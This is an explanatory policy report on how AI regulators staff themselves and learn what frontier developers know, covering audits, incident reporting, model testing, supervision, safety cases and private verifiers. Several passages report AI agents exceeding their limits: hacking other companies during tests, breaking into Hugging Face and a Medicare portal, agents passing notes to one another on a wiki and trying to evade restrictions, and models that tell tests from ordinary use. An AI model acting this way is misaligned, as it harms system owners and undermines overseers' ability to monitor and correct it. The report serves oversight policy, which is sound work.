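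In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecommunications policy, roaming charges and the distribution of technology funding. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. This inexperience matters less because opening a case against a large company requires knowing how the Commission reaches decisions, and the unit has Simon Möller, formerly of Google, as its lead on AI safety. New York made a similar choice with Gilman. Both offices will depend on whether their specialists can explain technical concerns that the head might not have noticed alone.

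The AI Office has only partly answered INSAG's question about how many of a regulator's experts have practical experience. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but people can have such backgrounds without having trained or tested a frontier model. Outsiders can't check how many of the staff have done so because the Commission doesn't publish the names of junior officials.

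### What Britain did differently

The British government gave UK AISI £100 million at the start, more than double the AI Office's budget, and freed it from much of the usual civil service procedure. The institute can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and had around 250 employees about two years after its launch.

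This shows that a government can recruit such people without matching company pay. It doesn't show which of the freedoms mattered most, because Britain granted them all at once and London already had a large AI industry. Uuk suggested that UK AISI may also attract staff because many of them work only on advanced models and have no regulations to enforce. A researcher might well prefer testing an unreleased model to checking a company's filings. If so, part of the AI Office's difficulty in recruiting comes from being a regulator, and better pay would remove only some of it.

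The gap between the two staffs is also smaller when only technical staff are counted. Only about 90 of UK AISI's 250 people were technical in August 2025, and Virkkunen's description implies at least 20 technical staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

### How many people the work needs

The number of staff a public body needs depends on how much of the checking it does itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics, examines both by comparing how nine industries audit their products or security. Eight cases are American: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

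For each industry, they rated seven conditions as low, medium or high, using the closest available public figures. For example, they used salaries to estimate how rare an auditor's skills were, and the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public worried about an industry. They then recorded who writes the audit methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The options were a public body, experts appointed by a public body, auditors chosen by the company, and the company itself.

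Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe or poorly understood, audits were expensive, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation fitted this description best. Private parties did most audits of accounts and radio devices, where the potential harm is smaller and there are many audits to do.

Stein and colleagues drew three steps for governments from this pattern. The first is to decide how critical an audit is. If the risk is serious or uncertain, the auditor must be independent, meaning a public body or experts it appoints. The second is to ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large volume of routine audits is a reason to use private firms. The third is to choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

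For frontier AI, they concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in tests for critical risks when those tests require access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could check a developer's governance, most of its security and its results on standard tests.

One estimate of staff numbers for AI regulation divides each American regulator's auditing staff by its industry's revenue and multiplies the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. The FAA, for instance, had about 29 auditing staff per billion dollars of industry revenue, which gives roughly 720 people for AI.

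| Field | Auditing staff | Scaled to AI in 2024 | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

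They concluded that if AI proves as critical as the industries at the top of the table, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU will need hundreds of auditors, including computer engineers, compliance specialists and experts in fields such as cybersecurity. The auditors will also need access on demand to models, facilities and security systems, and security clearances for the most sensitive work.

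Stein and colleagues call the numbers a first, rough approximation, and revenue is a poor guide to workload. If AI companies' sales quadrupled, the method would give four times the staff even if the same six companies released the same number of models. The nuclear figure is the least reliable, because it divides a few dozen officials by the small market for nuclear cybersecurity products. The study also counts regulators' staff without measuring how well they do the job. The FAA, for example, has 1,800 staff by this count, but its managers went against their own experts over the 737 MAX.

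The average deep-learning engineer earned between $150,000 and $182,000, the most of any occupation in the comparison, while a financial accountant earned between $85,000 and $95,000. An AI regulator needs staff as technical as the FAA's, and therefore has to recruit in a more expensive market than regulators of older industries do.

The longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), gives a better idea of the number by estimating how many people each task would take for a single model if the risks turn out to be serious. Expert probing for dangerous knowledge would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and so would using extra tools and full access to draw out the model's hidden abilities and tendencies. Judging the results would take 3 to 20 people and managing the project 2 to 5, each for a month. The total is 25 to 225 person-months, or roughly 100 to 900 person-weeks.

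As an illustration, suppose that developers release 20 new models or major updates a year and that each employee has 40 weeks a year for evaluations. The staff needed is the number of models times the person-weeks per model, divided by 40:

- Lower estimate: 20 × 100 ÷ 40 = 50 people
- Upper estimate: 20 × 900 ÷ 40 = 450 people

On the same assumptions, the 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit could test 15 models a year at the lower estimate and fewer than two at the upper, but only if they stopped all other work, including reading developers' risk assessments and investigating incidents. The annual average also understates the staff needed when releases coincide. Even at the lower estimate, testing one model would occupy 25 people for a month, so testing models from three developers at once would occupy 75.

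These estimates date from early 2024. Automated testing has probably reduced some of the work since then, but AI agents have added to it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now have to check every step the agent took, or they may miss a serious mistake.

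Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss wanted at least 200 for the compliance and safety units together, which had 72 in July 2026. Both figures are reasonable if the office is to test models itself. A staff of 160 could spend up to 320 person-weeks a year on each of 20 models, which is well inside the range above, or use some of that time for investigations instead. The safety unit alone would have to add about 30 people a year to reach 160, while the whole AI Office grew by about 20 between autumn 2025 and July 2026.

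Until then, the office has to choose what to leave out. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, warns against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control because those risks make headlines. AI Founders expects officials to act mainly on complaints. Touzet's approach looks best for a unit of 38 people, since superficial checks of every company would mostly consist of reading documents.

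### Ways around the shortage

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISSI should recruit talented people for short spells in government, or "tours of duty". Someone who would never accept civil service pay for a whole career might accept it for two years, and would bring up-to-date knowledge. But short-term staff take what they have learned with them when they leave, and an investigation can easily outlast their contracts. Those who plan to return to an AI company also have a conflict of interest. Farrell gave the Commission the opposite advice, which was to offer secure contracts. A regulator can combine the two approaches if permanent staff run the cases and keep the records while short-term staff do the testing. CAISSI is badly placed to provide that continuity because it has lost staff, and in November the head of its parent institute was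 also serving as its acting director. Transformer suggests that writing the centre into law might attract more people by making it more stable.

Governments can also use outside experts. The Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms to advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to The Brussels Times, its subjects include systemic risks, evaluation methods and which models the strictest rules should cover. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel lets the office consult specialists it could never hire, and their public standing could help an official defend an unpopular decision. But it adds little labour. If every member gave two days a month, the panel would do the work of about seven full-time employees.

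Contractors can add to a regulator's capacity. The AI Office already uses external evaluators and gets support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved experts under standing agreements, so that a regulator can call them in quickly when several models arrive together. This would suit peaks in the workload better than hiring permanent staff. Contractors still need security clearance and access to the models, and The Next Web reports that both the office and its evaluators have struggled to get access to some, including Anthropic's Mythos. The regulator also needs enough experts of its own to recognise poor tests, whether by its contractors or by private auditors whom developers hire.

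New York makes large developers pay for DIGIT. If six companies split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, a third of one per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for the law's heavier duties. The companies may not resist much, since OpenAI has asked for more government money for CAISI. Fees can grow with the industry, and they spare the regulator from competing with schools and hospitals for tax revenue.

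Fees need protection from both the companies and the politicians. If one of six equal payers left the state, the office would lose a sixth of its income or have to charge the others a fifth more, which gives it a reason to avoid driving anyone away. The American body that oversees company auditors also gets part of its income from a fee, but a separate agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its budget and the fee, so the payers don't control the amount. A government can still use fees to put pressure on a regulator under this arrangement, as the White House did with the NRC. A fee also wouldn't change the AI Office's pay scales. The AI Office could collect enough for 160 specialists and still be unable to offer any of them a competitive salary, unless the EU also gave it some of the hiring freedom that UK AISI has.

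## How a regulator learns what developers know

Even a well-staffed regulator knows much less about a model than its developer does. The developer has seen the training run, the failed tests and its agents' logs, and it decides how much of this to share. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. Officials can narrow it by reading what developers publish, receiving incident reports, demanding information, testing models themselves or staying in constant contact with the company. Each method in this list leaves the developer less choice about what officials see than the one before it, and takes more of the regulator's time.

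In November 2026, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing and that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator that only asks developers what they know will miss problems they haven't noticed, as well as any they keep secret.

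### Published documents and informal talks

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks, and system cards, which report their tests of a particular model. A regulator can obtain these at almost no cost, and outside researchers can check them too, but the developer chooses the tests and the wording. The EU AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many have published only a cursory summary or none.

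The AI Office also talks to developers privately. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with these "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. In a dialogue, an engineer can explain a half-finished test that would never appear in a published report.

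The weakness is that the developer can choose to say little. In March 2026, more than four months before the enforcement powers took effect, an AI Office official said that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies' hesitation matters more for safety because they generally have the more capable models.

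Some information can reach a regulator without going through the developer's management. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on a developer's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee can reveal that managers ignored a warning, which published documents are unlikely to mention. But officials can't count on whistleblowers coming forward, and those who do may know only one part of the company.

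### Incident reports

In an incident report, a developer describes something that went wrong and what it has done about it. The EU, California and New York require such reports but differ on what counts as an incident and how quickly developers must report it.

| Law | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay". The code of practice allows 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
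| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | DIGIT |

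The EU's list looks the broadest, but developers and officials can still disagree about which incidents are serious. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission that their models had hacked other companies during tests, before the incidents became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, a platform for software developers, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The same article says the law isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

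Definitions based on harm also tend to miss behaviour that is alarming but does little damage. Between May and July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers traced 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when. A safety regulator would want to know early that thousands of agents were passing each other notes, even though a single wiki edit harms nobody. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason, and in the United States they protect many pilots from penalties for mistakes the pilots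 report themselves.

A breach in Australia shows that a reporting duty can miss much more. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

California's reporting duty would probably not have covered the breach. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, while California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The duty might have applied if the agent had also deceived OpenAI's monitoring in a way that revealed a much greater risk of catastrophe. New York's shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because the state defines catastrophic risk in much the same way.

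The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the case better, but the report would have gone to Brussels. Even that is uncertain, because lawyers dispute how far the AI Act applies in the AI Office's investigation of the other hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). None of the three laws requires a developer whose agent breaks into a system to tell the system's owner.

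A similar duty in Australian law would have required OpenAI to report to the Australian government. The time saved would have depended on when OpenAI found out, because these deadlines start when the developer discovers what happened. Requiring developers to monitor their agents is therefore as important as requiring them to report what the agents do.

### The AI Office's first formal requests

Formal requests let officials choose the questions. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) both reported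 the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which The Star quotes in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. It left out some developers with which it was already in close dialogue. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

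The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. If the Commission instead adopts a formal decision, the company must answer and can challenge the decision in court. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes the same distinction for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model.

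The EU AI Act has only one kind of information request for the models themselves. Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for not answering or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In practice, the Commission seems to proceed in two steps. Euractiv reports that it can send a second request if a developer ignores the first, and that the developer risks a fine if it ignores both. The word "simple" therefore probably describes how the Commission intends to escalate, and a cautious developer would treat the first request as binding.

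Officials receive documents and answers that the company's lawyers have usually checked. The companies replied to the AI Office's August questions, but the office was still analysing the replies on 9 November, eleven weeks after it sent the questions. By then it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had seen individual incident reports but lacked an overall picture.

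The August questions were mostly about procedures, while the November questions were about events. A developer can answer a question about its monitoring procedures truthfully and at length without mentioning that the monitoring failed in June. The threat of a fine for incomplete answers helps only if officials have another source to check the answers against.

### Testing the model directly

A regulator can check a developer's claims about how a model behaves by testing the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to do this after consulting a board of the member states. Officials may test a model if the answers to their requests were insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

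The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for these evaluations, lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. To do so, the Commission must adopt a decision, rather than just send a letter, stating what the developer must provide and by when. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see the testers' questions and train its next model on them.

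Testers' depth of access matters because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. Testers who can only send prompts learn how well the refusals work, while those with the weights can train the refusals away and measure what the model can do. That gives a better estimate of the danger if someone steals the model.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This may rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because their main customers are developers. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it can rely less on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

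Even good tests can miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous answers at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n typical prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when p is more than about 3/n. After 3,000 prompts with no dangerous answer, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If users then send a million similar prompts a day, the model could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and some models can distinguish the two.

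### What voluntary access provides

UK AISI and CAISI have tested many more frontier models than any regulator, but always with the developer's consent. Developers have sometimes given both bodies access that would be hard to improve by law. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI versions of its models without safeguards, unreleased prototypes of its protections against biological misuse, and the hidden reasoning of the system that monitors for such misuse. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

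In the same account, OpenAI credited CAISSI, then called CAISI, with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Developers' system cards suggest a similar division of labour. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent credits UK AISI with finding several ways past the biological safeguards, and Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes UK AISI's tests of whether an early version of the model would misbehave. The cards mention CAISSI more often in connection with cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities. They are an incomplete record, because developers decide which findings to include and how to describe them. They matter more as a source on CAISSI,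 which has stopped publishing its own results.

These examples show that voluntary testing can get flaws fixed quickly, and a developer may well be more open with a tester who can't fine it. But the developer decides which model to share, with whom and for how long. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández reports, while the AI Office and its evaluators struggled to get it. A developer is also least likely to consent when it expects a bad result or is hurrying to release a model before a competitor.

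### Continuous supervision

A regulator that uses requests and tests sees a company only at particular moments. Bank and nuclear regulators watch the most dangerous companies all the time. The NRC's inspectors at each nuclear plant can walk into the control room, read the maintenance records and attend the morning meeting.

In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banking groups. Large banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. The team reads these, meets managers regularly and sometimes examines one subject in depth. Staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have described supervisors asking managers how they "got comfortable" with a decision. The answers can reveal that nobody examined the decision closely, which supervisors would not learn from a standard form.

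Supervisors usually start by checking how a company manages its risks and leave the risks themselves to the company. They look more closely when an answer surprises them. They can work from their own offices, as British supervisors mostly do, though one US bank regulator places examiners permanently in large banks.

The legal scholar Peter Wills has proposed this kind of supervision for frontier AI. A team of supervisors assigned to each developer could read the results of internal tests, samples of the agents' logs and records of the monitoring system's alarms. Under Wills's proposal, supervisors could also delay a model's release or order changes to it.

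The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still being tested, so a regulator that examined models only at release would have been too late. Developers also use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Supervising five frontier developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's would take only 75 to 100 people in total, though that is two to three times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit.

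Even under continuous supervision, employees can keep things from supervisors by discussing them in person, and supervisors depend on the company to sort more data than they could ever read. Close contact also raises the risk of regulatory capture. Supervisors may also know about a problem and not act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

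The AI Office has only some of the powers it needs. Mondaq notes that the Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system under its exclusive supervision, but the Act's rules on models let it only request information and conduct evaluations. The Office's compliance dialogues come closest to continuous supervision, but developers can still decide how much to say in them.

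### Safety cases

A safety case requires the company to argue, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas all the methods above rely on officials to find the problem. Britain adopted the approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Since the 1990s, operators have had to submit a safety case for each installation, and can't run it until the regulator accepts the case.

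*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments an AI developer might make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument fails as models become more capable.

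Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't help an amateur carry out a major cyberattack. It first lists the ways a model could help, then chooses test tasks to stand in for each. It reports that the model failed the tasks and argues that its testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. The conclusion fails if any of these steps does, for example if the list omits a method of attack or the testers gave the model poor tools.

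Reviewing the case therefore takes several kinds of expertise. Someone who knows how real attacks work has to judge the list and the tasks. A specialist in drawing out models' abilities has to judge whether the testers gave up too early, ideally by repeating some of the tests. A statistician has to check how much the results prove. Someone also has to notice what is missing from the whole argument, which is harder than checking what is there. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also consider a "risk case", in which another team argues that the system is dangerous.

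Without capable reviewers, a safety case can be worse than none, because it leads people to believe that a system has been examined when it has not. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's recent safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

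The EU's code of practice already uses part of the method. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. But the developer can go ahead without the regulator accepting its report, which an offshore operator can't do, so officials who object must show why the risks are unacceptable.

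## Handing oversight to companies and private auditors

A regulator that can't review a safety case itself can delegate the review. Aviation regulators have done this for decades. In March 2019, the acting head of the FAA told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do the certification work that aircraft makers' own staff did for it. Delegation also lets people who know the product well do the checking.

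To delegate oversight safely, an agency has to keep enough expertise to judge the delegate's work, a usable right to withdraw the delegation, and its own view of where the worst risks are. All of this takes experts, and agencies usually delegate because they have too few.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres, but it didn't explain the software in the pilots' manual.

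The FAA lets some companies approve parts of their own designs on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. Before 2009, the FAA appointed the engineers who did this work individually, and they reported directly to it. Under the newer system, Boeing's managers chose them and received their reports. Early in the 737 MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

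Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and to move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, but didn't send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers didn't, and neither did the officials who set pilot training requirements. Those officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the manual. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

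Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this and did not tell the agency. The FAA did not run its own test of the assumption, and accepted a design in which a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS.

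A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had felt such pressure. The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions and withheld information, and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". Problems other than delegation also contributed. Indonesian investigators found maintenance errors, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash even though its own analysis predicted about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix.

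Another committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, defended delegation in January 2020 as an effective part of a very safe system. American airlines did have an excellent safety record with aircraft certified this way. But a good average record is weak evidence that a new and unusual feature is safe, and an agency most needs its own opinion on such features.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a company picks as a delegate. Delegates can talk to the agency directly, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose any system that can act on critical controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until its own staff have validated assumptions about how pilots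 will behave.

The FAA has also taken back work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each MAX and had its own inspectors do it. It began returning part of the job only in September 2025. The FAA could do this because it has staff who can inspect finished aircraft. An AI regulator that had never tested a model would find it much harder to take testing back.

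MCAS is an even closer parallel, because Boeing expanded it after officials had formed a view of it. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. An auditor's report can be out of date within a month unless the developer must disclose its changes.

### Four designs for AI

Unlike Boeing's delegates, the private bodies in most AI proposals would be outside the company they check.

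| Design | Who pays | Who can dismiss whom | Skill the public body still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developers pay a private regulator | Developers can switch regulator; government can suspend or revoke its licence | Measuring whether private regulators achieve the required results |
| Certification in exchange for legal protection | Presumably developers, through fees | Developers can leave; the certifier can end a developer's protection; a government commission can revoke the certifier's licence | Judging certifiers' competence and spotting negligence |
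| Industry body | Member companies | The body can expel a member; a public agency can remove the body's officers or withdraw its status | Reviewing the body's rules and rechecking its inspections |
| Independent verification organisations | Developers pay the verifier | The Commerce Department can revoke the verifier's licence | Judging each verifier's test methods and when they have become obsolete |

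Regulatory markets are the most ambitious of these. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that government set the results it wants and license several private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods. Every developer would have to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. They argue that government engineers lack the incentives and investors to invent new ways of checking AI, and that leaving the job to industry standards committees would let companies make the political choice of how much harm to accept.

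One proposal uses the example of testing whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model can't give such help, and would make the licensing criteria more specific as it learned from those companies' work.

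In this market, developers would compare private regulators on cost and efficiency, because the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. That guarantee is plausible for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents. For a catastrophe that has never happened, experts would have to judge the tests, so government would still need some of the specialists it struggles to recruit. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model would reduce the shortage of expertise without ending it, and they cite the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing as a warning.

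Ball proposed making the system voluntary when he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification. A developer that met a private certifier's standards and passed a yearly audit could not be sued for harm caused by people who misused its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during internal testing.

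Ball relies on a shared penalty to discourage developers from choosing a lax certifier. If a certifier lost its licence, all its clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients. But the penalty might be too harsh to use. If one certifier served three of the six leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits on the same day.

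When there are only a few large auditors, it can be harder to punish one for misconduct. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, leaving four large firms. When prosecutors had a case against KPMG in 2005, they settled, partly because they feared leaving only three.

An industry body would probably be modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. Its board has more public members than industry members. But FINRA and its predecessor received several warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud before it collapsed in 2009, and did not pursue them properly.

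Developers could share safety findings through a similar body for AI. Ball notes that sharing them directly might break antitrust law. Developers would also be good at recognising a rival's shortcuts. But FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while a frontier AI body would have perhaps six. Those six would share an interest in modest rules, and the body would struggle to find experts who had never worked for any of them.

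### The verifiers in the American bill

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a draft in June 2026, has come closest to becoming law. The draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check every six months whether the developers were following their safety plans. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). They would also have judged whether the plans were good enough, which officials enforcing California's law don't have to do.

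The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) justifies private verifiers as more agile than a federal regulator. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, says the tests don't exist yet and somebody has to develop them fast, in response to those who would rather pay CAISI (now CAISSI) to run them. This is a good reason to pay several groups to work on testing, but a weaker reason to let them certify anyone, because officials would have to decide which of the new tests to trust.

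In July the sponsors moved these provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Licensed verifiers would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would need a yearly compliance audit from any competent third party without financial ties to them. A new under secretary of commerce would license verifiers after finding them independent of the AI industry and every element of their testing plans adequate. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

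The bill calls a model's risk acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe, given the likelihood and size of each. A private verifier would therefore judge both whether a test was sound and how much danger to the public a model's benefits can justify. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make that kind of choice. The under secretary could narrow that choice by setting minimum requirements, but the office would need a firm view of its own to do so.

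Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote as early as December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take over the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

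### How to reward a private regulator

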